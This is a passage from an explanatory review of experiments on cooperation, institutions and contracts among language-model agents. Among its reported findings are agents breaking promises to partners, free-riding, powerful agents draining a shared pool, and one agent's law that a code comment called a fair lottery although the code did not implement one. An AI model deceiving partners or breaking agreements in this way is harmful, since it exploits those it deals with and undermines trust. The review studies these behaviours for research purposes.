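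The similarity study ranks its best versions alongside contracting and just above mediation. That ranking matches the averages over CoopEval's four games, but the similarity study used only the prisoner's dilemma. In CoopEval's results for that game, contracting scored 84%, mediation 83% and repetition 77%, so the similarity score based on moral questions would come fourth. The two studies also used different models, so any ranking is rough.

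### What happens when people copy successful agents

Principals are likely to switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and then, over 1,000 steps, increasing the share of those that earned more against the current population. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021, because the models that sometimes cooperated lost out to those that didn't. With a mechanism, it rose to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediation and 0.999 for contracting. (The researchers couldn't run the calculation for reputation, where each agent's payoff depends on a whole series of partners.)

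The direction changes because the mechanisms make cooperation the more profitable choice. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, GPT-4o and Qwen earned less than the other models under both mediation and contracting, so the simulation reduced their shares. But the simulation could only change the mix of six existing models. It did not create agents designed to exploit a contract or a mediator, which would be a harder test.

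*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied selection in much larger groups of agents, with no mechanism to help them cooperate. Its example is an online service that many AI assistants share. Each assistant can use the service heavily for its own principal, but if too many do, it slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous and can't negotiate.

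To simulate such groups with little computation, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a program. A principal could read the strategy before using it. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. In the simulation, 512 users played three social dilemmas in groups of 4 or 64. Each user was more likely to copy another user's model and attitude (selfish or group-serving) if that user had earned more.

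In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the total payoff was low. The rules of the public goods game help to explain why. The pot doubles before the players share it, so an agent gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only about 0.03 of a unit in a group of 64. The programs also see only how many agents cooperated in the last round. In a group of 64, one defector lowers that number from 64 to 63, and no agent can retaliate against the defector without hurting the other 62.

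Together, the two studies suggest that competition between agents strengthens whichever behaviour the rules reward. However, they used different games and models, and nobody has yet tested CoopEval's mechanisms in the large groups.

### When agents must pay for enforcement

In the studies above, the software enforced contracts and followed the mediator's plan at no cost to the agents. In many real groups, members have to enforce agreements themselves. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment first run on people to test whether agents would pay for enforcement.

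Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how much to contribute to that group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members divided it equally. Members of one group also had a separate budget of 20 tokens for sanctions. A token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and a token spent on punishment took three away. Agents couldn't send messages, and their identifiers changed every round.

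If all seven join the sanctioning group and contribute everything, each ends the round with 52 tokens, including the unspent sanctions budget, compared with 40 if none contributes. But each token in the pot returns only 1.6/7, or 0.23, to the agent that contributed it, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. If the other six each spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18, more than it gained by free-riding. Punishing creates a second dilemma because each member would rather let the others spend their tokens on it.

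The table gives results for most of the models. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer, and the settings for o3-mini refer to how much it reasons.

| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Free-riders | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
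| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The first three are conventional models, and the rest are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily produce cooperation and may undermine it.

Whether free-riding was a failure depends on the agent's goal, and the prompts deliberately gave none. An agent that assumes it should collect tokens has good reason to free-ride when nobody punishes it. A lone free-rider among six full contributors would end the round with about 67 tokens, instead of 52 if it also contributed fully. An agent meant to serve the group should contribute. The choices o3-mini made at its high setting are hard to justify under either goal, because it earned less than the 40 tokens each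 agent would get if nobody contributed or punished.

The conventional models' success doesn't show that the institution worked, either. People in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. For Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o the ratio was 0.06 or less, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain their contributions. They seem to have cooperated by default, and a free-rider could probably have exploited them.

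The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. In newer experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, models without reasoning defected as consistently as those with it when there was no mechanism. Those agents were told to maximise their own points, so defecting was the correct choice. A principal who gives such instructions would find it more useful to know whether the agent starts to cooperate once the rules make cooperation earn more points.

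### When one agent has more power

Most of these institutions give every member the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests unequal rights in a game with the same doubling rule as the fishery described earlier. Four copies of a model share a pool that holds at most $120. Each agent can take up to $30 a round and earns one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool.

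In the second version, one agent is a boss that faces the same $30 limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, that agent is a king and can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool, and can lie about it. The next table shows how many of each model's five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King reports the stock |
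|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking everything is usually bad for the king as well. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that also takes $15 earns 5 points from its share and 15 from the $60 left in the pool, and the pool then refills. A king that takes all $75 earns 25 points, which is 5 more, but it gives up the 20 points it could have earned in every later round. Taking the whole pool therefore makes sense only in the last round or if the king expects the others to empty it first.

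In the published runs that lasted, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 came close to this strategy, taking little at first and a large share at the end. GPT-4o-mini's king took an average of 96% of what was left, and in every run the pool lasted only one round. Many of the collapses therefore look like poor planning rather than successful selfishness, and a rule can guard against poor planning. With GPT-5 in every role, the pool always lasted when the most powerful agent had a $30 limit and never did when it had none.

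## Experiments in which language models write the rules

In the experiments above, researchers designed the institutions, even where agents could fill in an amount or vote between proposals. In other experiments, language models write the rules in one of three ways: agents write laws for their own group, an outside optimiser writes rules for the agents, or a mediator drafts terms for parties that disagree.

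*Artificial Leviathan* (2024) was an early experiment in self-government by agents. Its agents lived in a simulation of Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where they first fought and robbed each other and later submitted to a sovereign. Other projects had agents write laws, but those laws often had no effect. Gregory Rehm notes in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that agents in one such system, NomicLaw, propose, justify and vote on rules that are never put into force.

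### Laws that run as code

Rehm built GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the GovSim fishery in which agents write laws as computer programs. The five agents are copies of one model, and the fish double each round as before. But each agent now needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that catches less makes up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good.

A game lasts up to 12 rounds, and each round has six steps:

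1. The agents choose how much to catch.
2. They discuss possible rules in ordinary language.
3. Each agent may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a common treasury or who belongs to the group.
4. Software tests the law on a copy of the game. It rejects a law that creates resources from nothing, for example, or sets a catch limit too low to live on. The author sees the error and gets two chances to fix it.
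5. The agents vote. They see a one-sentence summary of each law and a list of its immediate effects, but not the code.
6. Laws with a majority run automatically every round until the agents amend or repeal them.

Rehm compared these agents with others that could talk but could not make laws, at three levels of scarcity: abundance, duress and fatal scarcity. Under abundance, the lake's capacity stays at 100. In the other two conditions, it falls by up to 15 units a round until it reaches a lower level. Under duress, the surplus from the early rounds is just enough to cover the later shortfall. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can feed only four of the five agents in the long run.

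| | Abundance | Duress | Fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final capacity of the lake | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| Sustainable catch per round at that capacity | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
| Catch that five agents need | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Intact survival without laws | 52.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Intact survival with laws | 75% | 5% | 2.5% |

"Intact survival" means the game lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. Each percentage is based on 40 games, five for each of eight models. Two came from each of four companies: Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), Mistral (Large 3 and Small 4), OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini) and Alibaba (the 122B and Flash versions of Qwen 3.5).

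Under abundance, lawmaking raised intact survival by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 games to 30. Nearly half of that gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successes in five games to four. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one. The overall difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). The result is encouraging but needs a larger test. The advantage disappeared under duress and fatal scarcity.

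Some failures under abundance came from catching too little fish rather than from greed. Without laws, agents running on Mistral Large 3 never overfished and their lake always lasted, but on average more than three of the five starved. A catch limit can't solve that problem, and this model had no intact games with laws either.

### Voting on who has to leave

Under fatal scarcity, the agents have to shrink the group or find resources outside the lake. Across all three levels of scarcity, about one proposal in six came with a preview that named at least one agent for removal, but the agents passed 1.6% of these, compared with 35% of proposals for catch limits.

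Many of the proposed removal laws were harsher than necessary. Of the 118 proposed under fatal scarcity, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, although a full lake could feed four. Agents almost never voted for their own removal (6%), and those that would have stayed rarely voted for the laws either (18%).

Only one of the 91 passed. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The game then ran to the end without anyone starving, so it counts as the only intact survival under fatal scarcity, even though just one agent remained.

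The law's author had described it in a comment as a fair lottery, but the code kept the agents that had played the fewest rounds. All five were still in the game, so they were presumably tied, and the result would have depended on the order of names in a list. The voters could not have noticed this because they saw only a summary and the names of the agents that would be removed.

An agent that refuses to leave isn't necessarily making a mistake, since its principal would probably want it to stay. The vote resembles the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, because each member would rather someone else made the sacrifice.

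Most groups also failed when they didn't need to remove anyone. In one variation the treasury started with 100 units. At the lake's final capacity, a sustainable catch falls 7 units a round short of what five agents need, or 84 over 12 rounds, so a law sharing out the treasury could have kept everyone alive. Agents avoided starvation in only 11 of 40 games, ten of them with all five agents still present. Agents using extended reasoning also succeeded in 11 games, all of which involved removing members. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, agents succeeded in six games. Rehm cautions that these dictators also passed fewer laws than the voting groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

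Rehm took a law from one of the games and had agents vote on two versions that took effect at different times. The law suspends any agent that can't meet its basic needs once fish become scarce. One version took effect immediately, so the ballot named the agent that would be suspended. The other took effect only if the stock fell to 10 units. Agents approved the immediate version 8% of the time and the deferred version 55%. Two thirds mentioned the suspension when explaining their votes on the deferred law, so most understood what it could do.

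Part of this gap is reasonable, because a law that applies only in an emergency may never remove anyone. In the actual games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim when they passed, but only 24 of the 66 that named nobody. Still, when Rehm added a line naming the agent that the deferred law would remove, approval fell to 33%, even though the law was the same. Most of that drop came from agents whose own names were on the ballot.

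The agents' instructions mattered even more. In a separate test under fatal scarcity, agents with no extra instructions voted for their own removal 34% of the time. This rose to 91% of the time when a paragraph about duty to the community was added, and fell to 2.5% with one about putting their own survival first. The paragraph about duty also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper bound. An agent's vote on a law therefore depends heavily on what its principal tells it to value.

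### Rules from agents and rules from an optimiser

An outside author doesn't have to live under its own rules, and it can try out many versions before anyone uses them. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules written by an outside author with self-government. Each game had six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, divided into two teams. The "constitution" was a list of rules that the software inserted into every agent's instructions.

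The researchers used three environments:

- In a gridworld, agents collect wood, stone and gems for their team's building project over 80 turns. They can also attack or rob each other.
- In a 40-round public goods game, each agent receives 10 tokens a round, and the shared pot again grows by half. An agent can also spend a token to take three from somebody else.
- In a 40-round trading game, agents swap goods to meet private goals.

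Every ten turns, an overseer removes the agent with the poorest results.

Some groups played without a constitution, while others started with a blank one that they could amend every ten turns. Each agent could propose two changes, and then all the agents voted. The researchers call this deliberation, but they had switched off the debate phase, so agents voted without discussing the proposals.

The remaining groups received a constitution from an evolutionary search. In each of 30 iterations, a language model wrote variations on earlier constitutions, and software ran a game under the new rules and scored the result. The score was

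*S* = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with each part on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table gives the average scores over ten games per cell.

| Environment | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules did significantly better than the deliberated ones in the first two environments, but in trading none of the differences was significant. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no general rule helps much when the right offer depends on what the other side privately wants.

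The optimiser had several advantages besides being an outsider. Its prompt contained the scoring formula, and it could test candidate constitutions in complete games. Its constitution also applied from the first turn, while the deliberating agents had to play ten turns before they could write any rules. The comparison is therefore partly between rules tested in advance and rules a group wrote during play.

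In another 90 games, the researchers kept the evolved constitution for the public goods game but changed the number by which the software multiplies the pot.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

(Scores are comparable only within a row, because productivity is relative to what the group would earn if everyone contributed everything.)

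With a multiplier of 0.75, contributing destroys value. If all six agents put in 10 tokens, each gets back 7.5. The evolved constitution still required them to contribute everything, so its result went from the best to the worst. The deliberating agents could see the new multiplier and write rules to suit it. A principal who could run the search again would probably get a better constitution, so the test mainly shows the danger of leaving optimised rules in place after incentives change.

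### A penalty that nobody collects

The evolved constitution for the public goods game tells each agent to contribute 10 tokens, announce this, and spend one token on punishing a player that contributed less. With six players, each token contributed returns 1.5/6, or 0.25, to its contributor, so a player that keeps all 10 gains 7.5. If the other five each spend one token on punishing that player, it loses 15. Three punishers would be enough to make free-riding unprofitable.

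The best-scoring group of deliberating agents in this game wrote a different kind of rule, which required players to contribute between 1% and 10% of their wealth each round and said any shortfall would be "automatically adjusted". A player with 200 tokens who contributes nothing owes 2 tokens under this rule, but no part of the simulation deducts them. Niranjani and colleagues explain that the agents just read the rule and decide whether to comply. The same constitution set up an emergency relief fund and a scheme for redistributing wealth, which the software didn't carry out either.

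The software enforces neither the deliberated rule nor the evolved one. It never forces an agent to punish anyone, and each agent would be better off leaving the punishing to the others, as in the sanctioning experiment described earlier. But unlike the deliberated rule, the evolved rule calls for a command that exists in the game, so a free-rider loses tokens if agents follow it.

Niranjani and colleagues credit much of the evolved constitution's success to punishment, but their results don't establish this. The overseer's removals mean that the six agents play 180 agent-rounds out of a possible 240. If everyone contributes everything and nobody spends tokens on punishment, productivity is 180/240 = 0.75. Two of the six agents survive, so the score is

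0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.475

The evolved constitution averaged 0.472, so the agents must have contributed nearly everything and punished very little. The threat of punishment may have made them contribute, or they may have simply followed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Testing a constitution without the punishment rule would have distinguished between these explanations.

The games with a multiplier of 1 give another reason for caution. In these games, contributions redistribute tokens without changing the group's total wealth. Groups without a constitution nevertheless scored 0.422 instead of 0.475, so they must have lost wealth in some other way. The paper's appendix appears to rule out the obvious cause, punishment, because it defines conflict in this game as tokens spent on punishment and reports none in any run.

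None of the 30 deliberating groups proposed that agents pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. But 29 of the 30 groups adopted some form of administrative penalty, which suggests that they were willing to impose sanctions but assumed someone else would carry them out. Only ten of the groups played the game that had a punishment command. The optimiser's prompt listed that command but the published prompt for proposing amendments did not, so the deliberating agents may have forgotten which powers they had.

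### Mediators that draft for others

The Habermas Machine is the best-tested mediator that drafts terms for others. Tessler and colleagues trained it to help groups of people with different views on a social or political question find common ground (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

In the system built by Tessler and colleagues, each participant writes an opinion, and a language model drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. The participants criticise the draft, and the model revises it. Tessler and colleagues trained the system on data from successive rounds with human participants to produce statements that would win as much approval as possible.

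The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants also held more similar views after the process. Groups whose members only shared their opinions with each other did not become less divided.

But all the parties were people, and the statements didn't bind them. Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement about common ground, and most had little reason to hide what they thought. In the bicycle sale, by contrast, the buyer and seller would both gain by misstating their limits to a mediator. The study is good evidence that a language model can draft wording that people with different opinions will accept, but it doesn't test whether parties will keep to an agreement that requires them to give something up.

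Mediators can also help by suggesting better terms. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. The AI mediators suggested trade-offs about five times as often as the human ones. Sellers gained more from having an AI mediator instead of a human one when the dispute had more room for trade-offs, but this benefit was only just statistically significant.

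A language model can also write the mediator's rules. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a model studied 432 three-person conversations and wrote a playbook for running such discussions. One task was to divide real money under rules that gave the players unequal bargaining power. In 154 new groups, a facilitator with the playbook took 24.7% fewer turns than earlier facilitators that followed the researchers' prompts. Participants reported less friction and about the same productivity. The comparison groups came from the earlier study, so differences between the participants may explain some of the change.

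Tests with AI parties are harder to interpret. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) placed an LLM mediator in six negotiations adapted from Harvard Law School teaching material, with language models standing in for human parties. GPT-4.1 read each party's messages, inferred its position and scored how far the parties agreed. When the parties had instructions to compete, the agreement score rose by 10.65 percentage points with a mediator designed to recognise social and emotional problems, and by 7.01 with a generic one.

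Human judges usually agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two passages showed more consensus. But one of the five parts of the consensus score covers tone and willingness to compromise, so parties that merely became more polite would score higher. The score also doesn't show whether anyone would carry out the agreement.

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), language models take the roles of people in a legal dispute. Parties told to compromise or collaborate usually settled, while competitive parties did much worse. Giving them more turns to bargain helped only slightly. The simulation also showed signs of surface-level consensus, in which parties appear to agree without changing their minds.

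*Agoran* (2025) comes closer to a setting in which agents do business with each other. Its agents negotiate in a marketplace for managing mobile networks, and a mediator recommends a proposal. But part of each agent's score depends on whether it chose that proposal, so an agent can score well by following the mediator even when the proposal is poor for the agent's principal.

A stronger test would give the agents different principals with private limits, have a language model draft the terms, and let the agents decide whether to comply. Published work on LLM mediators does not yet seem to include such a test.

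### The powers behind the rules

The same rule can have different effects in different experiments, depending on whether the software enforces it. In GovSim-SelfGovern, an agent that wants a catch limit only has to set a number, and by default the software takes back any catch above it. The deliberating agents in the public goods game wrote a minimum contribution with much more care, but they had no setting that would make the software enforce it.

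Rehm argues that writing laws as code avoids a weakness of rules in ordinary language. Software can enforce a rule in ordinary language only after translating it into actions the software can perform. It may mistranslate proposals that its designer didn't expect, and the designer in effect decides which institutions are possible. With code, agents can see in advance what a law can change and test whether it works.

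The experimenter still chooses what the code can change. Agents could vote to remove each other because Rehm gave every agent an on-off switch that laws could flip. When the treasury started with 100 units, they proposed almost no removals. The software also measures every catch exactly and collects every penalty for free. A group of agents that serve different companies would need someone to do both, and would all have to trust the result.

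With those powers, a very simple law can be enough. Under abundance, a limit of 10 units per agent would prevent overfishing and leave each agent 3 units more than it needs. Agents with those powers could have passed this law in the first round, but in 10 of 40 games they failed to reach the end without starvation.

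## Experiments with contracts that agents write and must then keep

The rules in the experiments above governed whole groups, but most business agreements bind only two parties. These agreements also take time to carry out, so one side usually has to pay or deliver before the other does.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose a shop orders bicycle racks built to fit its wall. The racks are worth $500 to the shop and cost a workshop $200 to make, so the deal would create a surplus of $300. The two agree on a price of $350.

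If the shop pays first, the workshop can keep the $350 and build nothing, earning $200 more than the $150 profit from an honest sale. If the workshop builds first, the shop can refuse to pay more than $50. The racks fit no other wall, so the workshop is better off accepting the $50, even though it loses $150 on the job. Whoever has to go first can foresee this and may refuse, and then nobody gets any of the $300.

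Economists call the shop's tactic hold-up. The seller who fitted a child seat in the earlier example faced the same problem. Paying in instalments puts less money at risk at each step, but it doesn't remove the temptation at the last step. An enforceable contract removes it, for example by having a third party hold the $350 until the racks arrive.

### Contracts between learning agents

Some of the earlier work on contracts between AI agents did not involve language models. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022; journal version Haupt et al., 2024) used agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. One agent proposes a payment rule, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the software moves reward between them according to what they do.

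In one of the test games, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract can make the others transfer reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removes.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents can see everything that happens and can propose any payment rule within wide limits, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. The theorem behind CoopEval is weaker because it still allows an equilibrium in which every agent defects. In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, however, the proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps the whole gain, so the other agents are no better off than without a contract. Their guarantee can fail if more than one agent may make proposals.

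In the experiments, contracts solved most of the dilemmas, while letting agents give each other gifts did not. However, the researchers designed each contract by hand, and the agents chose only a number, such as the payment per piece of waste. The agents also could not break a contract, because the software changed the rewards directly.

Yocum and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, applied the idea to language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. They added a mechanism for judging what the agents had done and reported preliminary evidence that contracts improved the results.

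### Paying for a partner's moves

In more recent work, agents negotiate more of the contract themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built CT-Bench, a board game for two agents called Red and Blue. Both start in the top-left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of the same colour. Of the other 14 squares, half are red and half are blue. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the goal.

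An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. If both agents get there in six moves, the fewest possible, they have 20 chips left between them and score 140 points in total. The normalised joint reward is their actual total divided by 140.

In the main version of the game, an agent cannot hand over chips in advance. It can only promise to use its chips for some of its partner's later moves, such as two red squares in exchange for two blue ones. When the partner tries to enter one of those squares, the agent decides whether to keep its promise. This creates the same temptation as in the bicycle-rack example, because an agent can refuse to help once its partner has helped it.

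Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20, both agents can finish alone. On another 20, the mutually dependent boards, each agent needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the unequal boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. The prompts told the agents to be selfish and listed the best route for each side, so the game mainly tests how they deal with each other.

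Some pairs played without a contract. Others had up to eight turns before the first move to negotiate one of three kinds:

- In a coded trading contract, the agents agree which squares each will pay for. A separate language model, the judge, turns their agreement into a structured list, and both agents have to approve it. Software then transfers the chips automatically. An agent that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero.
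- In a natural-language trading contract, the agents negotiate over squares in the same way, but their conversation itself serves as the contract. The judge rereads it at every move and decides whether the move is covered.
- In a points contract, each agent offers the other between 0 and 20 of its points if it reaches the goal. Software makes the payment at the end, but nothing in the contract obliges either agent to help the other get there.

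The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and two sizes of Qwen3 (235B and 30B). Each played against a copy of itself. The last column of the table covers only the unequal boards and shows how often both agents scored more than they could have without interacting.

| Contract | Normalised joint reward | Both agents finish | Both beat their solo score |
|---|---|---|---|
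| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% |
| Coded trading | 0.89 | 79% | 6% |
| Natural-language trading | 0.75 | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 10% |

The coded trading contract was the only one that clearly raised the total. All of its average gain came from the three models that had done worst without a contract. Qwen3-30B rose from 0.52 to 0.82, Qwen3-235B from 0.66 to 0.90 and GPT-4.1 from 0.72 to 0.88, while the other three changed by at most 0.02. Qwen3-30B also had the most to gain from enforcement, since it kept only 6% of its promises without a contract, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 99%.

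A second version of the game supports the idea that the contract helped by solving a commitment problem. In that version, agents swap chips on the spot, so nobody has to trust a promise. The joint reward was 0.81 without a contract and rose only to 0.84 with the coded one.

The clearest example comes from a small cross-play test on the mutually dependent boards, in which GPT-4.1 as Blue played 20 games against Qwen3-30B as Red without a contract. GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises and averaged 3.2 points, while Qwen kept 6 of 102 and averaged 51.5. With a coded trading contract, which stopped Qwen from breaking its promises, both agents scored higher, with GPT-4.1 averaging 48.5 and Qwen 65.2.

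### Why the natural-language contract did worse

On the mutually dependent boards, both agents finished in 61% of games without a contract. That share rose to 79% with the coded trading contract and fell to 46% with the natural-language contract, which the judge enforced.

Misreadings by the judge don't seem to explain this. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves the judge had approved under natural-language contracts and found only three mistakes, though this check would not catch moves the judge wrongly refused. Contracts in both forms also covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game. The two agents need four chips from each other in total, so in both cases they usually had to arrange more help during play.

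Agents with natural-language contracts proposed an average of 1.4 further arrangements per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under coded contracts. In 94% of the cases where they declined to trade, they reasoned that the contract made trading unnecessary, compared with 74% under coded contracts. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement and overlooked what it left out.

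But the coded contract had another advantage. Both agents had to approve a short list of the covered squares, which gave them a chance to notice a gap. The natural-language contract had no such step. In a published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the agents first proposed chips of the wrong colour for some squares and needed several messages to correct the mistakes. A conversation like that is harder to consult later than a list. Giving agents a plain-English summary to approve would show whether the problem comes from the language or from the missing summary.

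The size of the effect is also uncertain. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once with each kind of contract, so most models' results on the mutually dependent boards rest on 20 games per contract. GPT-4.1 played each board five times with each kind. With the extra games, the share of its games on all boards in which both agents finished changed by 10 percentage points for natural-language contracts and by about 3 or less for the two coded forms, but the ranking of the contracts stayed the same.

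### Why both sides rarely gained on unequal boards

On an unequal board, Red typically scores 70 points by playing alone, and Blue scores nothing. Giving Blue one red chip lowers Red's score by 5 points but can raise Blue's by 75, so a trade can benefit both. If Red supplies the chip for one of Blue's moves and Blue supplies the chips for two of Red's, Red ends with 75 points and Blue with 65.

Without a contract, no pair reached an outcome in which both beat their solo scores. Coded trading contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. In 49% of these contracts, each agent paid for the same number of squares, an even swap that leaves Red with the 70 points it could have had without trading.

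Wyse and colleagues suggest that the agents couldn't plan the contract and the route together. Red benefits from Blue's blue chips only if it leaves its all-red route and crosses blue squares, so it must work out a new route before it knows what to ask for.

Points contracts avoid that difficulty, because Red can ask for a share of Blue's score. Agents playing Red did so aggressively, and in one game Red opened by demanding all 20 points and settled for 18, giving nothing in return. GPT-4.1 also got better terms as Red when it could see how badly Blue needed help, gaining a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when each side's position was hidden. But a points contract still leaves Blue dependent on Red's promise to pay for a move. When agents could swap chips on the spot, both sides beat their solo scores in 26% of games with a points contract and 20% without any contract, both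 higher than any rate in the main version.

### A contract to supply meals

CT-Bench has no random setbacks, so agents can know exactly what they will give up to keep each promise. Real suppliers face late deliveries and changing prices. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) adds these problems with ContractSim, a test in which a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract and then must decide each week whether to keep it.

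The customer has $200 and wants pizza, pasta and soup over 11 weeks. Six payment weeks alternate with five production weeks, so the customer makes the first payment before any delivery and the last after the final delivery. The caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. In some environments, prices vary, part of each order goes missing and ingredients spoil. Only the caterer knows how likely these events are.

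The agents negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. Another language model then translates the agreement into prices, quantities, payment dates and any clauses about what happens when something goes wrong. The translation is only for scoring. No software enforces the contract, and the agents cannot talk or renegotiate once they have signed it.

To judge the agents' behaviour, the researchers define three ideal players:

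- A rational complier earns as much as it can while keeping to the contract. Because accidents happen, the researchers require a plan that meets the terms with a probability of at least 95%.
- A rational exploiter does whatever earns it the most against a partner that complies. As the caterer, it takes the money and delivers nothing.
- A rational conditional complier keeps to the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then protects itself. In this game that means it stops paying or delivering.

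A contract's value to each side is what that side can expect to earn if both are conditional compliers. This measures how good the terms are, separately from whether the agents later keep them.

### Negotiating under uncertainty

Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much newer than the models in CT-Bench. They paired each model with itself and with the others in both roles, giving nine pairings. Each pairing negotiated three times in each of six environments. Of these 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement, but 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal.

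Without uncertainty, the contracts were fairly efficient, and some were as good as fully honest negotiators could have achieved. In the four environments with no or low uncertainty, all nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two with high uncertainty, seven of the nine did so when the customer valued the food highly, but only three did when the customer valued it little.

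The last environment leaves little surplus to share. Without uncertainty, the ingredients for a pizza cost $4, and this customer values the pizza at $12. With high uncertainty, the ingredients cost $6 on average and about a quarter of each order never arrives, so a pizza costs about $8 before any spoilage. The tomatoes for a soup cost about $3.33, more than the $3 the soup is worth to the customer, who still requires at least one a week. An agent that budgets from the listed prices can easily agree to a deal that loses money.

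The researchers compared the language models with a simple program that uses one of the concession strategies described earlier. Its target falls as the deadline approaches:

target = *m* + (*M* − *m*) × (1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/β))

Here *M* is the opening target, *m* is what the agent would get without a deal, *t* is the current round, *T* is the last round and β sets how early the agent concedes. A caterer that opens with a target profit of $60 and would earn nothing without a deal will settle for $30 halfway through if β is 1, or $45 if β is 0.5. The program accepts any offer that meets its current target. If an offer falls short, the program randomly changes it until the result meets the target.

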